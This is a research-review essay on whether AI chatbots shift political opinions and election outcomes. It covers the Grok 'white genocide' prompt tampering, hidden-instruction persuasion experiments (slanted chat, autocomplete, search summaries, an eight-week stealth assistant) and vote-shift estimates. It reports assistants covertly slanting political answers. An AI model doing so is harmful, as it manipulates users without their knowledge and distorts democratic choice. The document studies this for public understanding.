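On 14 May 2025, Grok began telling users of the social network X about "white genocide" in South Africa when they had asked about something else. The Associated Press found examples in conversations about baseball, video games and a streaming service's name change. Elon Musk's company xAI, which develops Grok, said the next day that someone had made an unauthorised change to the assistant's prompt, the standing instructions it receives before every conversation. The changed prompt directed Grok to give a particular response on a political topic.

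A newspaper usually needs many journalists to cooperate if it is to change its political slant, and anyone can buy a copy and see the result. One person seems to have changed Grok's answers for many people within hours. Users noticed quickly because Grok's replies on X were public and unrelated to their questions. If the new instruction had affected only answers to questions about South Africa in private conversations, it might have lasted much longer.

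An audit on 13 May would have found nothing wrong. *We Need Ongoing Monitoring of AI and Political Information* (Metaxa and Engler, 2026) argues for continuous checks. There is evidence that answers also drift without any scandal. *Large-Scale, Longitudinal Study of Large Language Models* (2025), by Sarah Cen and colleagues, followed models through the 2024 presidential campaign. Fortune (2025) reports that after Kamala Harris replaced Joe Biden as the Democratic candidate, models associated her more with words such as "charismatic" and "strategic", and Donald Trump more with "competent" and "trustworthy". The researchers couldn't tell whether the change of candidate caused these shifts.

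### Campaigns that write for chatbots

NPR reported that political campaigns and influence operations now write material in the hope that chatbots will repeat it, a practice known as generative engine optimisation. According to Bot Mutiny, ChatGPT has cited websites that look like local newspapers but promote Democratic candidates for the House of Representatives.

Imitating a local paper is a sensible tactic. In the Innovating for the Public Good study, local and regional news made up 17% of all citations, while campaigns' own websites made up 4.6%. When researchers asked about opponents' attacks on Democratic candidates, local news rose to 31% and reference sites such as Wikipedia fell from 18% to 4%. Partisan outlets supplied 8.3% of citations on those questions. The researchers didn't ask about attacks on Republican candidates, so the figures can't show whether one party benefits more.

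De la Fuente and colleagues found no sign that anyone had successfully manipulated the answers they collected, and 60% of the citations in answers about voting procedure went to government sources. But there are many official sources on how to vote, while a contest for a minor judgeship may have only a few pages written about it, and a campaign could write most of them. Claude's users most often wanted help choosing in contests like these.

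### Do people who ask an assistant end up better informed?

Audits compare assistants with a perfect answer, but people who don't ask an assistant usually search the web, which also contains errors. The UK government's AI Security Institute compared assistants with web search in randomised trials with 2,858 people. Participants first said whether they believed true and false statements about immigration, climate change, criminal justice reform and vaccines. They then researched two of the four subjects, chosen at random, with either a chatbot or a search engine, and judged the statements again.

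*Conversational AI increases political knowledge as effectively as self-directed internet search (2025)* reports that people who used conversational AI and people who searched the internet both became more likely to believe true statements and less likely to believe false ones. The two groups improved by almost the same amount, and this held across the topics, the models and the instructions the researchers gave the models. An assistant that makes mistakes can therefore leave people better informed than they were, and about as well informed as a search would have.

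This is good evidence that asking a chatbot about politics doesn't generally make people more ignorant. It applies best to big national subjects that thousands of reliable pages cover, but many of the errors in the midterm tests involved local rules that had recently changed. A list of true and false statements also measures knowledge of particular facts, and someone could score well after hearing only one side's arguments.

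The improvement may also depend on having access to the assistant. *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation (2025)* found that conversations with an AI made people less likely to believe false news but gave them no lasting skill at spotting it. One participant first judged a genuine story about an election in Kyrgyzstan to be fake, then became completely certain it was real after the AI described the country's political instability and said that soldiers often guard polling stations. But the same background would have made an invented story about that election sound just as plausible.

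## Do slanted answers change minds in everyday use?

Most people use an AI assistant to look something up, write an email or plan a budget, and don't expect it to argue for a position. A slanted assistant might still influence them. Researchers have tested this by giving people an ordinary task to do with an AI that secretly favours one side.

### Learning about a topic and dividing a budget

Fisher, Feng and colleagues (2024), in *Biased LLMs can Influence Political Decision-Making*, had 299 Republicans and Democrats do two tasks with GPT-3.5, an older OpenAI model. One group's AI had hidden instructions to take a liberal line, another's had hidden instructions to take a conservative line, and a third's had no such instructions. In the first task, people learned about obscure political topics, such as covenant marriage, a form of marriage that is legally harder to end. In the second, they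 played a mayor dividing money among four services. They showed the AI their plan, discussed it and then revised it.

In the first task, people mostly used the AI like a search engine. About 81% began by asking what the topic was, and only 6% asked for the AI's opinion. The AI still influenced their views. On topics that conservatives usually favour, the conservative AI increased Democrats' support and the liberal AI reduced Republicans' support. On topics that liberals usually favour, the liberal AI had no extra effect beyond the neutral AI's, which had already made people in both parties more favourable.

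The budgets also changed, including when the AI's slant opposed the person's party. The table shows the average change in each service's share of the money, in percentage points.

| Service | Democrats with the conservative AI | Republicans with the liberal AI |
|---|---|---|
| Education | −5.7 | +5.0 |
| Welfare | −2.7 | +3.4 |
| Public safety | +3.0 | −6.6 |
| Veterans | +5.5 | −1.8 |

Fisher and colleagues found no clear difference in the persuasive techniques the three versions used, but they did find differences in framing. For example, the conservative AI's answers put more emphasis on citizens' safety and veterans' sacrifices.

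About 54% of people who had a slanted AI recognised that it was biased, and the researchers found no sign that noticing the bias protected them. This is weak evidence, because only about 100 people noticed and they may have differed in other ways from those who didn't.

These slants were deliberate and strong. Commercial assistants also have leanings, which their developers may not have intended. In *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models*, Aldahoul, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) tested whether these leanings matter. They gave 43 models survey questions for American voters. About half of the models' positions on particular issues were more liberal than the average strong Democrat's. They then had voters discuss a policy with a model. A model told to argue for one side moved opinions by over 10 percentage points compared with a model without that instruction.

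Without an instruction, the models had no detectable effect. Aldahoul and colleagues had decided in advance on the smallest effect they would count as meaningful, and the experiment was precise enough to rule it out. A model's answers to a questionnaire are therefore a poor guide to its influence. One possible reason is that a model that has to answer "support" or "oppose" on a questionnaire may give both sides when someone asks it about the policy.

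### Suggestions that finish your sentences

Many email programs and word processors now offer to complete the user's sentences. Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023), in *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, asked 1,506 Americans to write a short post on whether social media is good for society. Some wrote alone, while others received suggestions from GPT-3 whenever they paused. The model had hidden instructions to argue either that social media is good or that it is bad.

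In a survey afterwards, 45% of people who had received the favourable suggestions said social media was good for society, compared with 35% of those who wrote alone. The favourable suggestions moved opinion by 0.22 standard deviations, and the unfavourable ones moved it by 0.19 in the other direction.

People did most of the writing themselves. On average, they wrote 63% of their sentences without accepting any suggested words and took only 11.5% entirely from the AI. Few noticed the slant. Even among people who disagreed with the AI, only 30% thought its suggestions were unbalanced.

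Mor Naaman, one of the researchers, later ran two more experiments with his team, involving over 2,500 people and topics such as the death penalty and voting rights for felons. Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues* reports that slanted suggestions moved opinions by almost half a point on a five-point scale. Opinions shifted even among people who accepted none of the suggestions.

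To look for an explanation, Bhat, Aubin Le Quéré and colleagues (2026), in *Reactive Writers*, replayed 19 people's writing sessions to them and asked what they had been thinking. Suggestions often appeared before the writers had worked out what they wanted to say, so the writers judged the AI's idea instead of looking for their own. They still felt in full control because they could edit or reject any suggestion.

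Bhat and colleagues also analysed 1,291 sessions and found that people who saw a suggestion about a subject were more likely to write about it, even after accounting for text they had accepted. The researchers compare this to agenda-setting. But the AI continues whatever the writer has already typed, so some of these people were probably going to raise the subject anyway.

The team warned people, before or after the task, that the AI was biased, but "nothing helped", Naaman says in Scientific American's *AI autocomplete doesn’t just change how you write*. Science News describes a disclaimer similar to the usual notice that ChatGPT can make mistakes.

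In overt conversations, by contrast, Orchinik and Rand's general warning about manipulation cut persuasion by nearly half, and the effect of their warnings didn't vary detectably from topic to topic. Warnings may work better in conversation because people can argue back. Those whom DiGiuseppe and Robison warned about ChatGPT's bias did so more, but someone in the middle of writing a sentence has nobody to argue with. The warnings were also worded differently, and no experiment has tested the same warning in both settings.

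A slanted AI can influence people who never chat with it. In *AI summaries in online search influence users' attitudes*, Xu, Dash and colleagues (2025) showed 2,004 people mock search results pages about debated health issues. Some pages included an AI summary that stressed either the benefits or the harms. The summaries moved attitudes toward their slant by about a quarter of a standard deviation. Summaries of harms also changed support for related policies by 0.23 standard deviations, while summaries of benefits had no clear effect on that support. Summaries of harms influenced attitudes more at the top of the page, where search engines usually put AI summaries, than in the middle.

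### Eight weeks with a persuasive assistant

In all these experiments, the researchers made sure that people encountered the slant, and asked for their opinions soon afterwards. Velez and colleagues wanted to know what would happen if people used a slanted assistant for whatever they liked over several weeks.

The researchers built their own assistant, with web search, voice and a phone app. It ran on the Chinese model DeepSeek V3.2, with Claude Sonnet 5 as an option. They emailed nearly 5 million registered voters in California, Florida and South Dakota, and 4,423 enrolled. People who already used another assistant could import a summary of their preferences.

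For the first four weeks, participants received small payments for tasks such as planning a trip or fact-checking political claims. This gave them time to get used to the assistant, and their trust in it rose slightly. In August 2026 the researchers randomly divided 3,160 of them into three groups:

- **Stealth persuasion (1,422 people).** For eight weeks, the assistant argued against the person's view of universal basic income whenever the subject fitted naturally into a conversation.
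- **Control (1,106 people).** The assistant had no such instruction.
- **Overt persuasion (632 people).** The assistant had no such instruction for eight weeks. Then, during the final survey, these people had one conversation with a chatbot that argued against their view of basic income.

Universal basic income is a regular payment to everyone, with no conditions. The researchers chose it because few Americans have firm opinions about it, politicians in both parties have supported similar ideas, and it is relevant to everyday conversations about jobs, money and AI. The assistant's hidden instruction was to mention the policy "in passing" and add one or two sentences for or against it, at most once per conversation.

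| | Eight weeks of stealth persuasion | One overt conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Shift in opinion, in standard deviations | 0.034 | 0.36 |
| Range consistent with the data | 0.00 to 0.07 | 0.31 to 0.41 |
| Shift on a five-point scale | 0.05 points | 0.49 points |
| Shift in a yes-or-no vote on $1,500 a month | 1 percentage point | 21 percentage points |
| Range consistent with the data | −1.6 to 3.7 | 16.9 to 24.9 |

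The stealth effect is only just distinguishable from zero on the full opinion scale. It is not distinguishable from zero when the researchers convert opinions into votes, counting people who supported the payment as "yes" and everyone else as "no". Weekly surveys showed no sign that the effect built up over the eight weeks.

The tenfold difference partly reflects timing. People in the overt group answered within minutes of their conversation, while people in the stealth group might have last read an argument weeks earlier. The researchers had planned another survey a month later but cancelled it because the stealth effect was so small, so nobody knows how much of the overt effect lasted. If it faded to about 40% of its original size, as GPT-4o's effect did over a month in the British study, it would be about 0.14 standard deviations, still four times the stealth effect.

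### Why the stealth effect was so small

The assistant rarely had a chance to argue, and it usually didn't argue when it could. These are approximate averages per person in the stealth group.

| Conversations during the treatment | Number per person |
|---|---|
| All conversations | 65 |
| With an opening to mention basic income | 18 |
| In which the assistant mentioned it | 2.2 |
| In which it argued against the person's view | 1.2 |

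The assistant mentioned basic income in about 3.4% of conversations. After five weeks, two-thirds of the stealth group had never seen it come up. The researchers then added an economics story to everyone's daily news digest and suggested economic topics on the home page. Even so, only 60% of the stealth group had encountered basic income by the end, and only 44% had received an argument against their own view.

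Among people who answered the final survey, being in the stealth group raised the chance of receiving at least one opposing argument by 51 percentage points. Dividing the effect of being in that group, 0.034, by 0.51 gives an effect of about 0.07 on the people the arguments reached, called the complier effect (the researchers' more exact figure is 0.068).

If the stealth effect was small only because the arguments were rare, the complier effect should have been about 0.36, the same as for the overt conversation, and the effect on the whole group should have been 51% of that, or about 0.18. The actual effect on the whole group was less than a fifth of 0.18. Either the arguments themselves must have been much less persuasive, or people must have forgotten them.

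Length is one likely reason. In a typical stealth conversation, the sentences that named basic income totaled 54 words, compared with 212 in a typical overt one. The stealth arguments were also often half-hearted. When the assistant was supposed to oppose basic income, it often described the policy and its benefits before expressing any doubts.

Forgetting probably contributed too. About a quarter of the people in the final survey had raised a suitable subject with the assistant in the previous 24 hours. Among them, the complier effect was 0.14, twice the overall figure but still well below 0.36. The researchers didn't plan this comparison in advance, and people who discuss the economy on a given day may differ from those who don't.

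More frequent arguments might not have made the assistant much more persuasive. The researchers used people's earlier conversations to predict who would give the assistant the most chances to persuade them. The top third had 2.4 times as many persuasive conversations as the bottom third, but their opinions changed no more.

The models could change people's minds about basic income. In a separate test with 1,000 people, a single overt conversation moved opinion by 0.56 standard deviations with DeepSeek and 0.82 with Claude.

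### When the conversation is already about the subject

Before the main experiment, the same researchers ran a test closer to what happens when a user asks about a political issue. In the third week, they paid participants to discuss social media with the assistant. For a randomly chosen half, the assistant had hidden instructions to argue that social media is good for mental health and not to mention any harms unless asked, while for the rest it had instructions to give a balanced account.

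The one-sided version moved opinion by 0.168 standard deviations compared with the balanced one, about five times the effect of eight weeks of stealth persuasion and about half the effect of the overt conversation about basic income. These ratios are rough because the subjects and the timing of the surveys were different. The assistant had secret instructions in both the social media test and the stealth experiment, which suggests that secrecy alone doesn't make a slant ineffective. The effect depends heavily on whether the conversation is about the subject.

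The effect fell to 0.10 after three weeks and was no longer detectable after nine. People became less likely to say that scientists agree social media is harmful, or that too much of it harms young people, but their support for banning it for under-16s hardly changed. The Fox News viewers who watched CNN also changed their beliefs more than their policy views.

### What slant costs the provider

A company that slants its assistant risks losing users if they notice. People with the stealth assistant agreed slightly more than the control group that their assistant felt biased and was trying to persuade them. They were also less willing to recommend it or keep using it.

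These differences were between 0.12 and 0.14 points on a five-point scale, and were only just statistically significant after the researchers corrected for the number of questions they asked. But opinion about basic income moved by only 0.05 points, also on a five-point scale. So the instruction seems to have put people off the assistant more than it changed their minds.

Nobody knows whether these users would have left. They sent about as many messages as the control group and trusted the assistant about as much. But they received $4 for every week in which they had at least ten conversations, so they had a reason to stay that ordinary customers don't have. On the other hand, they had read in the consent form that they might see persuasive material, which may have made them quicker to suspect it.

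Other experiments suggest that users dislike an AI that they think is against them. DiGiuseppe and Robison's stronger message about ChatGPT's bias reduced people's willingness to have another such conversation by 0.20 standard deviations. *Understanding and Supporting Online Discussion with Opinionated Chatbots* (Song, Yang and colleagues, 2026) found in a small experiment with 83 people that a chatbot that always disagreed with people changed their opinions more than one that always agreed, but they trusted it less.

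Velez and colleagues conclude that a company would have to persuade more openly to have much effect, and would then be easier to catch. This is a good argument about assistants that bring up politics uninvited, but it is weaker for those that give one-sided answers only after the user raises a subject. Such answers don't seem out of place, and most of the people who received slanted writing suggestions thought they were balanced. Regular audits could still discover the slant, but an individual user might not.

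### How far the result applies

Some features of the field experiment probably made persuasion easier than usual. Few people have strong views on basic income or a party position on it to defend. Payments kept people talking to the assistant, and changes to the platform steered them towards economics. The researchers estimate that reaching the same share of people without those changes would have taken 11 more weeks. A stealth effect would probably be even smaller on abortion or immigration, which came up far less often than money and work.

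Other features of the study made persuasion harder. The assistant's instruction was deliberately restrained, and software deleted some of its clumsier attempts before users saw them. A company could train its model to be persuasive instead of relying on an instruction. It could also favour one party on every subject, which would give it many more chances to persuade users but would also give auditors more evidence.

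A real slant would also push everyone in the same direction, whereas this assistant argued against each person's own view. About 60% of the stealth group already supported basic income at the start, so a company promoting the policy could gain new supporters only among the rest. The assistant moved opponents towards basic income by 0.057 standard deviations and supporters away from it by 0.022. The company might therefore move opponents somewhat more than the average of 0.034, though the researchers made this comparison only after seeing the data.

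Eight weeks is also short compared with the years some people spend watching Fox News. The weekly surveys showed no build-up, which is evidence against a large long-term effect, but each survey had only one question about basic income and couldn't have detected very slow growth.

The experiment also didn't test inaccuracy. The researchers told the assistant which side to take, not whether to tell the truth, and they didn't compare true arguments with false ones. The social media test has the same limit. Its balanced instruction described the research as mixed, so people who came to doubt that scientists agree about the harm may even have become better informed. Both experiments tested slant, and a false claim in an ordinary conversation could have more or less effect than a one-sided true one.

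The results are least reassuring for people who bring up politics themselves. They give the assistant a chance to discuss it, which the stealth assistant usually lacked, and they are likely to read a full answer rather than two passing sentences. As Velez and colleagues point out, such people tend to follow politics closely, and their opinions are usually the hardest to change. But a loyal party supporter may know nothing about a ballot measure on water bonds. A voter who asks an assistant what that measure would do is in much the same position as the people who asked Fisher's slanted AI what covenant marriage was.

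## How far could AI assistants move public opinion?

A slanted answer about water bonds can influence only the voters who ask about them. The experiments show how discussing politics with an AI affects people, so an estimate for a whole country also needs the number of people who have such discussions. No study has measured the total effect. The estimates below are original calculations that combine published measurements with some assumptions. Readers who doubt an assumption can substitute another number.

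### How many people ask

In an October 2026 Pew Research Center survey of 5,273 American adults, 8% said they were using chatbots to find information about that year's elections (*Pew finds 8% of U.S. adults use AI chatbots for election information*, 2026). Among all American adults, that is about 21 million people.

Survey estimates of chatbot use vary widely depending on the question. In June, Pew Research Center (2026) reported that about four in ten adults used chatbots to search for information, but only 13% used them to get news. Stanford Impact Labs' *Leveraging AI to Inform American Voters* cites recent surveys in which 10% to 15% of Americans used chatbots to learn about elections. Verasight's *Views on AI in elections* (2026) found that 47% of people aged 30 to 49, and 65% of people aged 65 or over, never used chatbots for political information, which leaves far more than 8% who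 sometimes do. Somebody who once asked ChatGPT what a tariff is might count as a user in Verasight's survey but not in Pew's October one.

In Caucus AI's *Who's Asking AI About the 2026 Election?*, 21% of voters under 35 said they would actively seek election information from chatbots, compared with 8% of those over 65.

Anthropic analysed American conversations with Claude from one week in September 2026 and found that about 5.75% touched on politics, public policy or social issues. Elections or voting were the subject of 0.51%, and in about 0.01% users asked whom or what to vote for. Interest rose steeply as the election approached. Anthropic reports that on Election Day about 10% of American conversations touched on politics and more than 5% were about elections or voting.

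In *Talking Politics with Artificial Intelligence*, Zu (2026) studied a wider range of assistants, using 4.30 million conversations from three public collections. About 3.9% contained at least one political message, under a broad definition of politics that includes asking how a state benefit works or drafting a complaint to a government agency. In the largest collection, 3.3% of conversations were political and 4.8% of those concerned elections, so elections came up in only about 0.16% of that collection's conversations.

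Most of this use was practical. People were looking for information or an explanation in 64.7% of political messages, writing or editing something in 13.0%, and summarising, translating or otherwise processing a document in 11.8%. They were giving an opinion or arguing in only 9.4%.

Zu warns against treating these figures as estimates for all AI users, because the conversations come from people who agreed in some way to make them public. This makes a large difference. Among conversations that users deliberately shared through a public link, 18.7% were political.

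Free Systems' *Mapping America's Political Conversations with Claude* used another set of Anthropic's data, from April and May 2026. Politics was the main subject of about 0.5% of American conversations, just behind photo editing. (Anthropic's similar figure of 0.51% covers only elections and voting.) About 3% of the political conversations, or 0.015% of all conversations, ended in advice or a recommendation, close to the 0.01% that Anthropic found by a different method. In eight states that held primaries in May, the political share rose by about 20% compared with 22 states that voted later.

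### From conversations to people

If 0.51% of conversations are about elections, the share of people who ever have such a conversation could be much higher. That share depends on how many conversations each person has and whether the same few people keep raising the subject.

Participants in the eight-week stealth experiment had an average of 65 conversations each. At a rate of 0.51%, 65 conversations include 0.33 about elections. If the subject is equally likely to come up in anyone's conversation, the share of users who raise it at least once is

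1 − (1 − 0.0051)^65 = 28%

About half of American adults use chatbots, so that would be 14% of adults. But some people are much more interested in elections than others. If everyone who raises the subject does so four times, only 8% of users raise it (0.33 divided by 4), or 4% of adults.

Pew's 8% is between these figures, and would be consistent with them if each person who asked about elections asked about twice. The agreement is encouraging but rough. The experiment paid people to keep using the assistant, so 65 is probably too high for an ordinary user. The September rate is too low for the last days of a campaign.

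Requests for voting advice make up 0.01% of conversations, so by the same calculation 0.65% of users, or about 0.3% of adults, would ask for it. If these requests became ten times as common in the final week, as conversations about elections did on Election Day, the total would be about 0.7% of adults.

Pew's 8% is a share of adults, but we need shares of voters, and people who ask about elections are more likely to vote. Free Systems expected 40% to 45% of adults to vote in the midterms. If everyone who asks about elections voted, they would make up about 18% of voters, and the 0.7% of adults who ask for advice would make up about 1.5%. The estimates below use low and high values of 8% and 18% for people who ask about elections, and 0.3% and 1.5% for people who ask for advice.

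### The model

The change in a party's share of the vote is

shift = share of voters reached × net share of answers tilted one way × effect per person reached × share of the effect that lasts

The net share is the percentage of answers that favour one party minus the percentage that favour the other. If 60% of answers favour Party A and 40% favour Party B, the net share is 20%. An assistant that agrees with all its users may have a net share near zero, because its answers favour whichever party each user already prefers. It could make people more stubborn without changing an election result.

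The effect per person has to be in percentage points of the vote, and many published figures are not. For example, *AI Chatbots Are Reshaping Political Persuasion* (Bailey and Torres, 2025) reports that an AI supporting Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards her on a preference scale. *AI chatbots can effectively sway voters* (Waldron, 2026) reports shifts of 10 percentage points or more, but among opposition voters. If they are half the electorate and nobody else changes, a 10-point shift among them moves the whole electorate by 5 points.

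The election experiments by Lin and colleagues did measure how people would vote. The effects ranged from 2.2 percentage points for Donald Trump to 9.8 for Pierre Poilievre in Canada. These figures compare an AI that supports a candidate with one that supports the rival, so the effect of overt persuasion compared with a neutral assistant should be about half as large, or roughly 1 to 5 points.

A one-sided answer to someone who only wanted information should shift opinion less than overt persuasion does. When an assistant gave a one-sided account of social media and mental health, the effect was about half that of an overtly persuasive conversation about basic income. Halving the estimate again gives 0.5 to 2.5 points for a one-sided answer. This is the weakest step in the estimate, because the two conversations were about different subjects and neither was about a candidate.

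The low value for the share of the effect that lasts is 40%, since 36% to 42% of GPT-4o's effect in the British study remained after a month. The high value is 100%, because many people ask AI assistants just before they vote, so the effect has little time to fade.

| | Voters reached | Net share tilted one way | Effect per person (points) | Share that lasts | Shift in the vote (points) | Votes per million |
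|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scattered errors, low | 8% | 0% | 0.5 | 40% | 0 | 0 |
| Scattered errors, high | 18% | 4% | 2.5 | 100% | 0.018 | 180 |
| Shared slant, low | 8% | 50% | 0.5 | 40% | 0.008 | 80 |
| Shared slant, high | 18% | 100% | 2.5 | 100% | 0.45 | 4,500 |
| Overt persuasion, low | 0.3% | 50% | 1 | 40% | 0.0006 | 6 |
| Overt persuasion, high | 1.5% | 100% | 5 | 100% | 0.075 | 750 |

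### Scattered errors

The low value is zero, because errors that favour each party equally cancel out. The high value assumes that 20% of answers contain a significant error, as in the BBC and EBU study, and that 60% of those errors happen to favour one party and 40% the other. The net share is then 4% (20% × (60% − 40%)). Even this is a high estimate, because it assumes that each error is as persuasive as a completely one-sided answer.

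The model doesn't include people who fail to vote because an assistant gave them wrong information. Suppose 8% of voters consult an assistant, a quarter of them ask how to cast a ballot, 5.9% of the answers contain a mistake that could keep someone from voting, and one in ten people who receive such an answer acts on it. About 118 of every million voters would then fail to vote. That is more than the number of people a shared slant would persuade under the low estimate.

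The parties might not lose votes equally either. If 60% of those 118 people supported Party A, perhaps because assistants' users are younger than other voters, Party A would lose 24 more votes per million than Party B. Errors with no political lean can therefore help the party whose supporters use assistants less.

### A shared slant

The high estimate is for a country where all the main assistants favour the same party in every answer about the election. Nothing like that has happened. Aldahoul and colleagues found that models not instructed to take a side had no detectable effect on voters, so the effect of today's assistants could well be zero.

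The estimated shift also depends heavily on the effect per person. The 2.5-point figure comes from Canada. Using the American figure of 0.5 points, with every other input still at its highest value, reduces the shift from 0.45 points to 0.09.

The stealth experiment gives another estimate. Using a slanted assistant for eight weeks moved a yes-or-no vote on basic income by 1 percentage point. This is an intent-to-treat effect, so it already includes the 56% of participants who never received an argument against their view. Multiplying it by the share of people who raise the subject would count the lack of exposure twice. It should instead be multiplied by the share of adults who use an assistant at all, about half, which gives 0.5 points.

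This is close to the high estimate, but we can learn little from it. Halving the range consistent with the data, −1.6 to 3.7, gives −0.8 to about 1.9. Most voters also have firmer opinions about the parties than about basic income.

### Overt persuasion of people who ask for advice

People who ask an assistant whom to vote for are inviting persuasion, but very few people ask. An assistant that urged all of them to vote for the same party would move the vote by less than a tenth of a percentage point, even with every input to the estimate at its high value.

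People who ask an assistant how to vote may be easier to persuade than participants in an experiment, who hadn't asked for help. Suppose, at the extreme, that they all follow the assistant's recommendation and that half would have voted that way anyway. The effect per person would then be 50 points instead of 5, and the overall shift would be 0.75 points (1.5% × 50). So this form of influence would become important only if many more people asked, or in contests where many already do. Anthropic reports more requests for help with judges and ballot measures, but doesn't report what share of voters in those contests ask.

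### Compared with Fox News and a close election

DellaVigna and Kaplan estimated that Fox News added 0.15 to 0.2 percentage points to the national Republican vote share in 2000. The high estimate for a slant shared by AI assistants is more than twice Fox's effect, but the version that uses the effect measured in the United States is about half of Fox's. Scattered errors would have at most about a tenth of Fox's effect.

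In a two-party race decided by 1 point, the winner loses if slightly more than 0.5 points of the vote switches sides. None of the estimates in the table is that large. But George W. Bush won Florida in 2000 by 537 votes out of about 6 million, so he would have lost the state if 269 of his voters, or about 45 per million votes cast, had switched to Al Gore. Even the low estimate for a shared slant is larger than that.

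The 2000 presidential election in Florida was so close that almost anything affecting a few hundred people could have decided it, such as a confusing ballot paper or a rainy afternoon in one county. That an influence could have changed the result is therefore little evidence that the influence was large. Still, no estimate above zero is small enough to rule out an effect on the outcome of some election.

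### What the assistant replaces

These estimates compare a flawed assistant with a neutral one. In practice, someone who stops asking an assistant will ask somebody else or do without, and the alternative may be worse. The assistant's real effect is the difference between using it and using that alternative.

Assistants have barely replaced other sources of breaking news. In a 2025 Pew poll described in Mediaite's *Overhyped?*, 36% of adults turned first to their preferred news organisation, 28% to a search engine, 19% to social media and 1% to a chatbot. In the British trial of assistants and web search, people learned about the same amount about policy from each. If an assistant's users would otherwise have searched the web, they might have met most of the same errors there.

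In minor races, voters who don't use a chatbot may have no information. Several voters interviewed for NPR's *People are asking ChatGPT to help them decide how to vote* (2026) said they use chatbots for contests that get little news coverage. One interviewee, Adam Johnson of West Virginia, spent hours going through his whole ballot with ChatGPT. When he asked about immigration, it said it had found little detailed material from the Democratic Senate candidate and had avoided assuming that she held the usual Democratic positions. A voter who knew only her party would probably have assumed that she did.

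But replacing a worse source can make the total effect larger. Suppose half of a country's voters read a newspaper that moves them 3 points to the left, and the other half read one that moves them 3 points to the right, so the effects cancel. If everyone switches to an assistant that moves them 1 point to the left, each person gets a less slanted source, but the country as a whole moves 1 point to the left, which is a new reason for concern about elections.

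### What it costs to persuade a voter

A campaign that wants to use its own chatbot has to find people willing to talk to it. Chen, Kalla and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose*, built this into their estimates by using two of Zaller's steps, receiving a message and accepting it:

cost per person persuaded = cost of reaching one person / chance of persuading that person

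One experiment measured acceptance by having 5,198 Americans talk to Claude 3.5 Sonnet, watch a three-minute video of a teacher, or watch an unrelated video. Claude and the teacher both argued that illegal immigrants should be eligible for the lower fees that state colleges charge residents. Each raised support by about 13 percentage points, of which about 5 remained a month later. In a second experiment, with 5,267 people and three issues, a newer version of Claude was no more persuasive overall than campaign ads lasting 30 to 60 seconds.

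To measure the cost of exposure, the researchers bought advertisements on Meta's platforms inviting people to chat with an AI. They spent $199.74 and got 55 conversations. They also tried offering people $1 to take part, and worked out the cost of recruiting through Prolific, a company that supplies paid survey participants. They compared these costs with the price of YouTube advertisements that viewers can't skip.

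| Method | Cost of reaching one person | Assumed lasting effect | Cost per person persuaded |
|---|---|---|---|
| YouTube advertisement | $0.05 | 0.05 points | $100 |
| Chatbot, through advertisements | $3.68 | 5 points | $74 |
| Chatbot, through advertisements offering $1 | $2.64 | 5 points | $53 |
| Chatbot, through Prolific | $2.39 | 5 points | $48 |

The chatbot looks cheaper because of an assumption about how well each method works outside an experiment. Chen and colleagues assumed that the video would keep only 1% of its effect on YouTube, and that the chatbot would keep all of its effect. The 1% was the lowest estimate from the 12 experts they asked about the video. The median was 14%, which would reduce the cost of persuading someone through YouTube from $100 to about $7. If the chatbot also kept only 14% of its effect, its cost per person persuaded would rise from $74 to more than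 $500.

The researchers acknowledge that they may have overestimated the chatbot's effect. In the transcripts, people who arrived through Meta were less willing to engage with it than the paid survey participants were. The researchers also describe their results as the cost of a vote, but the experiments measured support for a policy, which is usually easier to change than a vote.

Their evidence on scale is more convincing. Of the 8,253 people who saw the advertisement offering $1, only 73 sent the chatbot at least two messages. At that rate, showing the advertisement to 130 million adults would produce about 1.1 million conversations and persuade about 57,000 people. In the same team's later tests, newer models were more persuasive than campaign advertisements, but they can't persuade the 99% of people who never start a conversation.

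These costs limit campaigns much more than they limit the companies that make popular assistants. Millions of people already ask ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini about elections, so a company that slanted its answers would pay almost nothing to reach them. It would risk losing their trust, or a scandal if someone discovered the slant.

### Will the effects stay small?

Felix Simon, who studies AI and news at the Reuters Institute in Oxford, argues in *AI is persuasive, but that’s not the real problem for democracy* that AI is unlikely to swing elections in the near future. He compares the fear that it will to the panic over Cambridge Analytica, a company that claimed it could sway voters by matching advertisements to their personalities. Later research largely discredited such claims. He points out that political views are hard to change, that people distrust political messages, and that any message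 has to compete for attention. He also doubts that people would talk to a persuasive AI as readily if they weren't paid to.

The evidence mostly supports him. Only about 1% of the people who saw an offer of $1 to chat accepted it, and eight weeks of stealth persuasion had almost no effect. But his argument is about outsiders who push messages at people who don't want them, and it applies less well to a slanted answer to a voter's own question. One reader of Free Systems' analysis suggested that such answers might have more effect than an experiment would show, because people tend to ask about things they are unsure of. No experiment has tested this for voting.

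Free Systems argues that political conversations can matter even if they are a small share of the total. Facebook executives used to point out that politics made up only about 6% of what users saw, but this did little to reassure people who thought the platform was changing elections.

Use is also growing. According to Civic Tech Field Guide's *Elections and AI in 2024*, elections accounted for less than 0.5% of Claude's use that year, and just over 1% in the weeks before the vote. The 2026 figure of more than 5% is for a single day and covers only Claude's consumer app, so the size of the increase is uncertain. More people also used Claude during the 2026 midterms than during any earlier American election. If half of all voters consulted assistants about an election, the high estimate for a shared slant would rise from 0.45 to 1.25 points.

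Growing reliance could also increase the effect on each person. An academic interviewed by VCU News warns that chatbots sometimes cite real sources that don't support their claims, which makes errors harder to recognise. Users who see a citation and don't open it may trust the answer more than they should.

Effects might accumulate with repeated use, depending on how they fade. Suppose a voter has one slanted conversation a month, and 40% of its effect remains a month later. If the effect keeps shrinking at that rate, the total never exceeds 1.67 times the effect of one conversation (1 + 0.4 + 0.16 + …). If the remaining 40% is permanent, the total after 12 conversations is 5.4 times the effect of one (1 + 11 × 0.4). The lower figure seems more likely, because the effect of the one-sided conversation about social media was undetectable after nine weeks and the stealth experiment showed no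 build-up. But no experiment has followed people who used a slanted assistant for years.

The net share of answers tilted one way can be close to 100% when a few companies supply most of the answers, or when their models all copy the same false poll. It could also change within hours, as it did when somebody altered Grok's instructions.

The model leaves out people who never use an assistant but read something written with one. Writing and document work made up about a quarter of the political messages in Zu's collections, and some of that text presumably had other readers. If one political conversation in 1,000 shaped a news article that 20,000 people read, each conversation would reach an average of 20 readers, in addition to the person who had it. The effect on each reader would probably be smaller, and an editor might catch the mistake, but the total effect on readers, which nobody has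 measured, could still be larger than the direct effect.

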